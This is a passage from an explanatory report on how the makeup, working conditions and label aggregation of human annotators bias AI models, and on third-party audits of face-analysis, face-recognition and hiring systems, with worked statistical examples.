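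Confidence could have a similar effect to length, because a firm statement can sound more knowledgeable than a hedged one. One participant in Wu's trials chose a cautious explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, as opposed to a more confident one. The trial then replaced it with a reply that flatly and wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised the replacement as "specific and accurate". But the participant's original choice was the cautious reply, as was that of the PRISM participant who asked about South Africa. Two examples can't establish whether people generally prefer confident or cautious replies. A proper test would compare replies that state the same facts with different degrees of certainty.

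### Working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress at work can also bias preference data. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate sympathy, unconditional validation and prolonged comfort before any advice. They present no new data to test this hypothesis.

Their evidence comes mainly from related jobs. Reports on content moderation and safety labelling describe repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads, insecure contracts and little mental-health support. Some of those workers may also compare chatbot replies, and comparisons can involve conversations about suicide or abuse. But the reports don't establish how common this is, or whether strain affects which replies workers choose.

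If it does, a small shift in the ratings could have a large effect on the chatbot's replies. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. An even split would become 53–47, a score gap of 0.12. With λ = 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either reply would then give the comforting one about 77% of the time. The 20% and 15 points are illustrative values from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, and nobody has measured the real ones.

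Data workers' accounts make it plausible that working conditions affect their ratings. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Half described the metrics for staying in good standing as somewhat unclear, and another 36% described them as very unclear. Of the 69% who had target times for tasks, more than half felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. One former worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

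The survey probably overstates how common these problems are. A union group and an advocacy organisation recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents also included content writers and search evaluators, so the figures aren't specific to preference annotators. Even so, the results suggest that time pressure is a simpler source of bias than emotional strain, because an annotator without time to check two long replies may judge them by length, layout or tone.

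Many annotators could face the same pressures at once. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* reports that SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found at least 30 intermediaries supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. SOMO's researchers argue that these clients can influence working conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines. If a deadline pushes all the annotators towards the same shortcut, their ratings will contain a systematic error.

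Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that annotators will increasingly prefer validating replies as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of what each annotator saw and when, which developers and their contractors seldom publish. Even a clear trend could reflect a change in the tasks rather than in the annotators. Time pressure is easier to test, because a developer could randomly give some annotators more time for the same comparisons. If those with less time chose the longer reply more often, the deadline would be affecting what the reward model learns.

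## Does a more diverse group of annotators make models less biased?

Eckman and colleagues say that a developer whose annotator pool is skewed can recruit more varied people, train the annotators to answer consistently, or weight their labels. Consistency training suits questions with a right answer, but on matters of opinion it could raise agreement by teaching everyone the same view. Recruiting and weighting are meant to match the labels to a population, but neither helps much if the developer then combines the labels in a way that discards the added views.

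### Training on one group's ratings

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person read five chatbot replies and rated every reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, and about three people rated each reply. The prompts all concerned gender. An "uncensored" model wrote the replies, and it was sometimes given instructions, for example to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

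Ali and colleagues report that men's odds of calling a reply toxic were 18% lower than women's. If 40% of women called a reply toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants' odds of calling a reply emotionally aware were 44% higher than White participants', so if 40% of White participants called a reply emotionally aware, 49% of Black participants would. Conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals', so 40% of liberals would correspond to 46% of conservatives. Ratings from participants in Germany and the US did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

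These estimates are more trustworthy than POPQUORN's, because many people rated a few replies each and the regression included a term for each participant. The analysis included 70 comparisons, so three or four should have looked significant by chance alone. Seven looked significant, and four of those had p-values of 0.001 or less.

The team then trained seven models, each on ratings from a single group, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of higher- and lower-rated replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than training on men's. The share of replies that counted as emotionally aware was 4.9 percentage points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on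 conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

These results don't show that White participants gave better feedback, because the standard was GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness, which two human experts checked on only 50 replies. Black participants may have a different standard, but they did not rate the trained models. The experiment therefore can't show whether training a chatbot on a group's ratings makes it better for that group.

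All seven models also learned from the same people, and the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The models could therefore agree because of a chance difference in who took part.

### The rating scale and the handling of disagreement

Ali and colleagues also changed how they processed the ratings. Some of these changes mattered more than whose ratings they used:

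| Choice in training | Effect on toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale instead of two answers | 0.044 lower |
| Average rating instead of majority vote | 0.071 lower |
| Every rating instead of majority vote | 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 0.139 lower |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ratings only | 0.203 lower |

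The effect of the scale is only slightly larger than the effect of gender. Everyone answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers made the two-answer version afterwards by merging the answers on each side and deleting the neutral ones. They therefore measured the effect of discarding information, and people who saw only two options might have answered differently.

Keeping every rating when annotators disagreed reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement provides useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

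Most of the benefit may simply come from using all the ratings, whether or not the model is shown that people disagreed. Like majority voting, averaging reduces each reply to a single rating and hides the disagreement from the model, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Majority voting works badly with three people and five possible answers. If they answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", no answer has a majority, and the study's rule picks one at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than always using the first person's rating (0.146).

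Requiring unanimity did worst, with a reduction of 0.039, but it also left the least data. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so only about 260 of the 1,761 remained. A fair test would compare the methods on equal amounts of data.

### Does lower toxicity mean less bias?

A reply can be polite and still stereotype people, such as one in the study that praised women as "caring, compassionate, and nurturing". A third of the replies that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as stereotypically biased. Ali and colleagues collected ratings of stereotyping but scored the trained models only on toxicity and emotional awareness, so they can't say whether any of the models stereotyped less. They also didn't compare how the models treated different groups of users.

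If the only aim were to minimise toxicity, the results would favour an all-women annotator pool, since a mixed pool would probably produce a result between the women's and the men's. Supporting the paper's conclusion that inclusive approaches improve safety would require a different experiment that compares a diverse pool with a uniform pool of the same size.

The findings may also not apply to the chatbots most people use. The seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all were versions without the usual safety training, so there was plenty of toxicity to reduce. Two of them scored about as well as random guessing on a general-knowledge test. One would also expect men's and women's ratings to differ most on prompts about gender.

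A better test of representation is whether training moves a model towards a group's own views. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used opinion survey answers to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to match 13 US groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They then tested the models on 265 held-out questions. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the untrained models chose the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. After training with DPO, they chose it 40.6% of the time, while their rate of choosing another group's answer fell slightly, to 28.0%. Training therefore moved the models towards the target group's views, but they still missed its answer on most of these questions.

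It also worked better for some groups than others. Democrats started with a better match than Republicans and gained more, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. Zhao and colleagues caution that these differences aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may be further from the original model's or less consistent among themselves.

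Training models to match a group's opinions also changed their other behaviour. The researchers gave the models Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers gave those authors less validation than before, and most models trained on Democrats' answers gave them more, though the posts contained no clear sign of the author's politics. A developer who checked only how well the opinions matched would miss these changes.

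### Weighting the labels to match a population

Weighting is meant to correct an unbalanced annotator pool without recruiting more people. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

Suppose 80% of a pool's labels come from group A, which flags 20% of items as offensive, and 20% come from group B, which flags 40%. The raw rate is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

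If the population is evenly split, each label from A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each label from B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate is

0.8 × 0.625 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40% = 30%

This is the rate that an evenly split pool would have given. But the estimate now leans heavily on a few people from group B, which makes it less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula for this loss in 1965, which CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* sets out for users of the statistical language R. When the weights average 1, as they do here, the variance grows by a factor of 1 plus the variance of the weights:

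1 + 0.8 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.2 × (2.5 − 1)² = 1.5625

So 100 labels carry about as much information as 100 / 1.5625 = 64 labels from a balanced pool.

Kalton, Brick and Lê explain in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that unequal weights are only one component of the design effect. Repeated answers from the same people are another, and for POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings that component alone was about 12.8. If the two components roughly multiply, a pool with both problems has a design effect of about 20, so 5,000 labels from it give about as much precision as 250 independent, equally weighted labels.

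Weighting can make the label on a single post less accurate. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B would flag a post, the raw share is 6 points too low on average. But with fewer than about 40 labels on the post, the noise that weighting adds typically exceeds the bias it removes, and few datasets have that many labels per item. The problem affects a model less because the model learns from thousands of posts, and much of the noise averages out.

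*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns the weights into copies of labels, which any training program can use. In the example above, multiplying both weights by 1.6 gives 1 and 4. The developer keeps each label from A and adds three copies of each label from B. The dataset grows from 100 labels to 160, but it still holds only about as much information as 64 equally weighted labels. If a post has four labels from A and one from B, the annotator from B now counts as much as the other four together.

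The team tested this with simulated annotators. Using 3,000 tweets with human labels, they simulated two equally common types of annotator: a lenient type, less likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and a strict type, more likely than average to do so. The representative dataset had six labels from each type on every tweet. The unbalanced dataset had six from the lenient type and three from the strict type, and the adjusted dataset was the unbalanced one with each strict label duplicated. The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset.

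The adjustment mainly improved calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. The adjusted model was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative labels, while the unbalanced models became less well calibrated as the two types of annotators differed more in their labeling. The F1 score, which is based only on yes-or-no predictions, hardly changed, because a model that estimates that 75% of people would be offended instead of 80% still calls the tweet offensive. The difference matters to a platform that hides posts only above a certain probability.

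For hate speech, the adjustment gave no clear benefit across all tweets. Only about 17% of the labels were "hate speech", and at some settings even the representative data gave worse calibration than the unbalanced data. Results were better on tweets that divided annotators almost evenly, where the makeup of the annotator pool matters most.

The simulation's design also favored the method. The two types of annotators differed by 10 to 60 percentage points on most tweets, while the difference between men and women in Ali and colleagues' study implies a gap of about 5. With a gap of 10 points, the unbalanced pool's labels are off by less than 2 points on average, so there is little to correct. The simulated annotators also differed only in group membership, so weighting by group was bound to help. Real demographic traits explain little of how people label, and weighting removes bias only if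 the traits it uses are related to the labels. If younger and older people in a pool judge posts alike, for instance, weighting by age reduces precision without correcting any bias.

Weighting also requires accurate population figures and honest answers from annotators about themselves, and Eckman and colleagues say annotators don't always answer honestly. It can't represent a group that has no annotators in the pool.

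A developer who weights the training data should weight the test data too. *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, a 2026 guideline for health research, compared models trained with and without survey weights. The models performed about equally on an unweighted test, and the benefit of weighting appeared only when the test was weighted to match the population. If a developer can make only one of the changes, the guideline recommends weighting the test. That would reveal a poor fit to the population, though it wouldn't correct the model.

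### Turning many answers into one label

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. Xu and Jurgens point out that it can override experts as easily as minorities. It also produces the same label from a 6–4 split as from a 10–0 split.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating how reliable each annotator is and giving the more reliable ones more weight. Their method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes. It compares each annotator's answers with those labels to estimate how often that person errs, then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be right. It repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

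For example, suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls a post hateful and the others disagree. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the post is hateful are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 8.4 to 1

The method therefore assigns an 89% probability to the answer that lost the vote, which is useful when one annotator is a doctor and the others are guessing.

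The method can go badly wrong when annotators differ in outlook. Suppose eight of ten annotators share one reading of a set of posts, while the other two belong to the community the posts target and recognise insults in another 30% of the posts. The provisional labels follow the eight, so the method estimates that the two are only about 70% accurate. If it rates the eight at 95%, each of their votes counts about 3.5 times as much. When a later post goes to both community members and one of the eight, the one outvotes the two. The method counts the minority's disagreement as error and gives their view less influence than a simple majority vote would.

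*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) presents GroupAnno, which adds demographic groups to this approach. The researchers studied Wikipedia comments, each labeled by about ten annotators. Native English speakers marked 16.9% of comments as toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Women marked 16.4% as toxic and men 12.1%.

Their model gives each annotator two accuracy rates, one for toxic comments and one for harmless comments. It assumes each rate is near an overall average plus adjustments for the annotator's groups and personal habits. The group provides a starting guess that matters less as evidence about the individual accumulates. Suppose people in an annotator's group usually catch 80% of toxic comments, and the model treats this as worth ten observations. If the annotator catches one of the first four toxic comments, the estimate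 is (8 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 64%, well above the observed 25%. If the annotator has caught 100 of 400, the estimate is 26%, close to the observed 25%.

On toxicity, GroupAnno did only slightly better than a method that modelled individual annotators without their groups. A classifier trained with GroupAnno was 96.2% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the individual-only method and 79.1% for a classifier trained on majority votes. Majority voting is the weaker comparison because the reported scores imply that no more than about 15% of the test comments were toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would have beaten the majority-vote one. Even in artificial data, where the groups' accuracy rates differed by 20 to 50 percentage points, adding groups improved the inferred labels by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

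GroupAnno also assumes that every comment has one true label. Its correction makes sense if native speakers flag more comments because they catch insults that others miss, but there may be no error to correct if the groups have different standards. Xu and Jurgens describe a later method, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate answer for each subpopulation.

Another approach is to predict each annotator's answers separately. A shared part of the model processes the text, and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's answer. The developer can then average the predictions, report how divided people are likely to be, or choose whose predictions to count. Jury Learning, a system from 2022, lets a developer specify the makeup of an imagined jury. For the post that 20% of group A and 40% of group B would flag, a jury with six members from each group would give an average of 30%.

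These models need many labels from each person, and they learn an annotator's carelessness as well as their views. People often give the same item a different label the second time, so some of what the model learns will be noise. Newer versions represent each annotator as a point in a shared space, so when someone has given few labels, the model can also learn from people who answer similarly. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) adds that modelling individuals can invade their privacy, because it may require identifiers or a survey of every annotator.

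A platform that must either delete a post or leave it up still has to combine the annotators' judgments at some point. Keeping those judgments separate until then lets the platform see how the decision would change with a different jury of annotators.

### Whose views should count?

None of these methods can choose the population. Suppose a post insults a group that makes up 5% of the public. Within the group, 80% find it offensive, compared with 30% of everyone else. The share among the whole public is

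0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% = 32.5%

A perfectly representative pool would therefore label the post inoffensive by majority vote. A random pool of 12 people would have a 54% chance of including nobody from the insulted group. If the developer gave the group and everyone else equal weight, 55% of the weighted vote would call the post offensive, and the label would flip even though nobody's opinion had changed.

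*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes diversity from representation. A diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative pool roughly matches the population's proportions. The 12-person pool could be representative without being diverse enough to include anyone the post insults.

Which of these a developer needs depends on the annotators' role. If their role is to apply the chatbot designers' judgement at scale, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that worries about representation are misplaced. The annotators should then agree with the designers, even if that favours people like the designers. Changing the pool of annotators wouldn't take power away from the designers, though some may object to their having that much.

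If annotators supply evidence, the pool should include people who know different things. A few members of the group targeted by a coded slur might explain its meaning, which a thousand other people would miss. Their number doesn't need to match the group's share of the population.

Representation matters most directly if annotators have authority, meaning that their answers should count because the public ought to have a say in how the system behaves. But even a representative pool can leave small minorities permanently outvoted, as the 32.5% figure shows. Some people therefore think minorities should have more influence than their numbers would give them, though labelled data can't settle how much more.

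Training a separate model for each group still means choosing between views within that group. Zhao and colleagues rewarded each model for giving its group's most common survey answer and penalised it for giving any other. If 40% of Republicans chose one option and 35% chose another, the "Republican" model was trained to reject the second. The political groups also left out respondents who leaned towards neither party.

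There is little evidence that recruiting a more diverse group of annotators makes models less biased. Lai and colleagues measured how closely existing models resemble annotators from different groups, but they didn't train models on labels from different groups. A convincing experiment would train models on the same number of labels from different mixes of annotators, then ask new members of each group to judge the models.

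### When expertise should outweigh representation

The case for representation is weak when a question has a right answer. Suppose members of the public can identify a cancer in a scan 60% of the time and a specialist can do it 90% of the time. Even if the public's mistakes were independent, about 40 people would have to take a majority vote to match the specialist. If they shared a misconception, adding more people might never be enough.

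Experts can also disagree in ways a developer should preserve. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* gives the example of radiologists from different clinical settings, who may reasonably disagree about whether a faint shadow is a sign of disease. If all the annotators come from one hospital, the model could learn that hospital's habits as if they were medical facts. In this case, choosing radiologists with different medical training probably matters more than matching the population's age or gender.

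On contested questions, experts have a weaker claim to decide for everyone. Ali and colleagues argue that technical expertise should serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it. But the public's judgement can be prejudiced. In the earlier example of a hiring model trained on ratings of job candidates, a representative sample of adults might also have rated women as less suitable. Their labels would reflect the population's views but would be a poor guide to who could do the job. Records of job performance would be a better target, if they were fair.

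Many tasks involve both kinds of question, and a developer can separate them. A doctor can judge whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine gives the right dose, while patients can judge whether they understand it and find it respectful. If the developer combined their ratings into one score, a reply that gave a dangerous dose could still score well because it was clear and respectful.

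## Do outside evaluators find bias, and does it then get fixed?

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a system and is independent of its developer. They seldom see the training data or know who labelled it. They usually have only the finished product, which they can test on new cases to see whether it works worse for some groups than for others.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two test sets that were standard for face-analysis software in 2017. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

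They therefore built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. The members came from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden), all of which ranked highly for the share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They judged gender from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, or about 270 people.

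In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. The table shows the share of each group's faces that the software got wrong. (The paper calls this one minus the positive predictive value, but its other figures fit only the plainer meaning.)

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
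| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Looking at gender or skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's product was wrong about 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African photographs, which were consistent and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as about 10%, but that is still less than half the rate for darker-skinned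 women.

The audit could show the disparity but not its cause, because none of the companies said what data they had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

### The re-audit

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to about 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Nobody had given the companies the test set, so they probably had not just tuned their products to it, although the photographs came from public websites.

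Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. This suggests that general progress in the technology had not fixed the problem everywhere, and that public exposure may explain why the named companies improved.

The comparison is too weak to prove that the audit caused the improvements, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate was 50% then, it would have improved by about 19 points without being in the audit, which is more than IBM did. The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments in AI and their market share. Kairos was included in the re-audit partly because it had publicly discussed the first audit, so it was not a clean comparison. IBM released its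 new version so soon after receiving the paper that some of the work may have begun earlier.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon again after the re-audit had named it. The study used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, with 20 pictures of each person. In October 2019, the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy in gender classification was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. For Clarifai, which no previous audit had covered, it was 19.10 points.

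The gaps in estimating age, however, were 29.47 points for Microsoft, 29.10 for Amazon and 11.21 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may motivate companies to fix only the task the auditors tested. The results fit that explanation, but they come from very few people. Clarifai's 19.10-point gap amounts to about 76 of a group's 400 photographs, which could happen if the software misclassified nearly every picture of just four women. Amazon's result also can't be compared directly with its 31.37% error rate in 2018, because celebrity photographs may be easier to classify.

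### Hidden photographs at NIST

Research like Gender Shades did not test face recognition, although many people cited it as evidence against the technology. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that guessing someone's gender takes one photograph, while face recognition compares two and declares a match if their similarity score reaches a threshold. Face recognition can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false negative).

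The three researchers work at NIST, which tests recognition software on sequestered test data, meaning data that a trusted body keeps hidden from developers. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs from US police, visa, immigration and border records. Developers can't train on photographs they never receive. For the 2019 report, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

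False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests the makeup of the training data matters. Some highly accurate database search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

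A hundredfold difference matters most when police search a large collection of photographs. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 3 in every million pairs of different people from group A and 300 in every million from group B. If police search photographs of 1,000 people for someone who isn't among them, and everyone pictured is from that person's group, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.3% for group A and 26% for group B. This assumes the software compares the face with each photograph separately, which not every system does.

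NIST has continued the tests, and its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that rates each algorithm by the ratio between its worst and best false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The 2019 report mainly compared countries and gave a broad range for many algorithms, "10 to beyond 100", so no single figure in the new table is comparable.

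Better accuracy might not narrow this gap, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. An algorithm that improves will have fewer false negatives at that threshold, but its false positives can remain just as unequal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reviews the results since then. The evidence suggests that face recognition has become much more accurate, with error rates roughly halving every two years in some evaluations, but that accuracy still differs between groups. It is less clear how much those gaps have narrowed since 2019.

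Performance on NIST's photographs may also be a poor guide to performance in police work. According to the same report, there have been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after mistaken face matches, mostly of Black people. One of them, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested him without corroborating evidence, so an algorithm with equal error rates across groups would not necessarily have protected him.

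### Audits of hiring

Hiring audits are harder than face-recognition audits. Face-recognition auditors know whose face is in each picture, but hiring auditors seldom have a reliable record of who would have been good at the job, so they often compare each group's pass rate instead.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and then decide whom to shortlist for an employer. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

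Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. For full-time jobs, 9.00% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, though Spanish law has no such threshold. For part-time jobs, the rates were 12.12% for women and 11.74% for men. The records contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% didn't list gender, so the audit couldn't show whether the platform, the staff or differences in qualifications caused the gaps.

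The gender gap had mostly closed before the audit reporting it was published in 2026. It narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the agency had no documented programme to reduce it. Over the same years, the share of all candidates who were shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. If women's and men's chances had both halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points without any change in their relative chances, which would account for roughly three-fifths of the narrowing. An auditor who had published the gap in 2018 and measured it again in 2022 could have credited the audit with all of the narrowing. This is another reason for caution about the Gender Shades re-audit.

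Both LinkedIn and outsiders have audited Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates, so the two audits can be compared. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes LinkedIn's method for reordering search results. The software calculates the shares of men and women among the matching candidates, then fills the list from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring person from whichever group is furthest below its share. LinkedIn reported that the method raised the worst-off group's representation in the first 100 places from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%, on average.

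Behzad, Devic and colleagues (*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, 2026) checked LinkedIn's candidate rankings without the company's knowledge. They ran 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates, and inferred gender mainly from first names. Two of the researchers also labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, and their labels matched the inferred gender 95% of the time.

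In nearly every job-specific search the team analysed, women's share of the first 25 places was lower than their share of all the candidates found. The gap almost disappeared by the third or fourth page. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the worst-off group's shortfall in the first 100 places was significantly larger than LinkedIn had reported. When the team repeated searches on later days, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or 50.

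Some shortfall is unavoidable in a short list. If 30% of candidates are women, their exact share of 25 places is 7.5, and seven places is only 93% of that. But Behzad and colleagues allowed for rounding and still found a shortfall at the top. Mistakes in guessing gender probably don't explain it either, because random mistakes would tend to make the groups look more alike. The audit's main weaknesses are that it used few searches, all made from New York, and lacked information about the current system. LinkedIn may have replaced its 2019 method, so the audit is decent evidence of a disparity but can't show which part of the software causes it.

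A much larger study examined hiring algorithms from a single vendor, Pymetrics. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that researchers from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities analysed more than 4 million applications that the algorithms had screened for 156 employers. More than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to prompt federal scrutiny for discrimination. When many employers use one vendor, an applicant may encounter the same flaw repeatedly.

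Mandatory audits have produced less information. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers covered by the law, which found that only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. These audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results had more reason not to post them.

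A tool can also look fair because it doesn't work. For example, a program that gives every applicant the same score would pass any test for group differences. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, gave eight AI platforms matched fictitious résumés to test for racial and gender bias, then tested whether the platforms could detect when a résumé did not suit the job. Several that had seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

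### When the answer key is wrong

An audit can miss a bias if it checks a model against the same skewed records the model was trained on. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and 300 in each group are qualified. Past managers recorded all 300 qualified men as qualified, but only 200 of the qualified women. A model that reproduces the managers' judgements will miss 100 qualified women, but an audit that uses those judgements as the correct answers will find no errors for either group.

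A model that correctly identified all 600 qualified people would appear to make 100 errors, all in women's favour. Selective testing of patients can mislead auditors of hospital software in the same way.

An auditor can compare selection rates without relying on the labels. The model that copies the managers selects 30% of men and 20% of women, a gap any auditor would notice. But the auditor would see the same gap if the managers had been right and a smaller share of women were qualified. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that a researcher who assumes the true rates are equal can sometimes work out whether skewed labels could have produced a dataset.

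Another method is to change an application's name and pronouns and see whether the model's score changes. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives what this would reveal about a model that perfectly predicts skewed ratings. If past ratings were b points too high for men and b points too low for women, the expected difference between the male and female versions is

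difference with accurate ratings + 2b × (p_m − p_f)

Here p_m is the average probability that the applicant is a man, given the male version of the application, and p_f is the same probability given the female version. If b is 0.5 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the skewed ratings add 0.8 points to the difference. If the model's inputs reveal nothing about gender, the skewed ratings add nothing. The test doesn't require correct ratings for comparison, so errors in past ratings can't hide the bias. But it only detects a response to the details the auditor changed, and a model may also penalise women for other details, such as a career break or a degree from a women's college.

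Auditors can also look for suspicious labels where a model disagrees with the annotators. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) used this approach on images and found that the method became less sensitive when the model had learned the annotators' systematic errors. Auditors can confirm labeling errors more directly with a small set of carefully checked labels.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combined a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones and roughly halved the variance of their results, about as much as doubling the number of labels would. With the managers' skewed labels, however, the method would give more precise results that were still wrong.

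Skewed labels are also among the more harmful faults in training data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers relabelled some positive cases from a disadvantaged group as negative. This made the trained models considerably less fair than reducing the group's share of the data did. An auditor who uses the developer's labels may therefore miss this fault.

### From a finding to a repair

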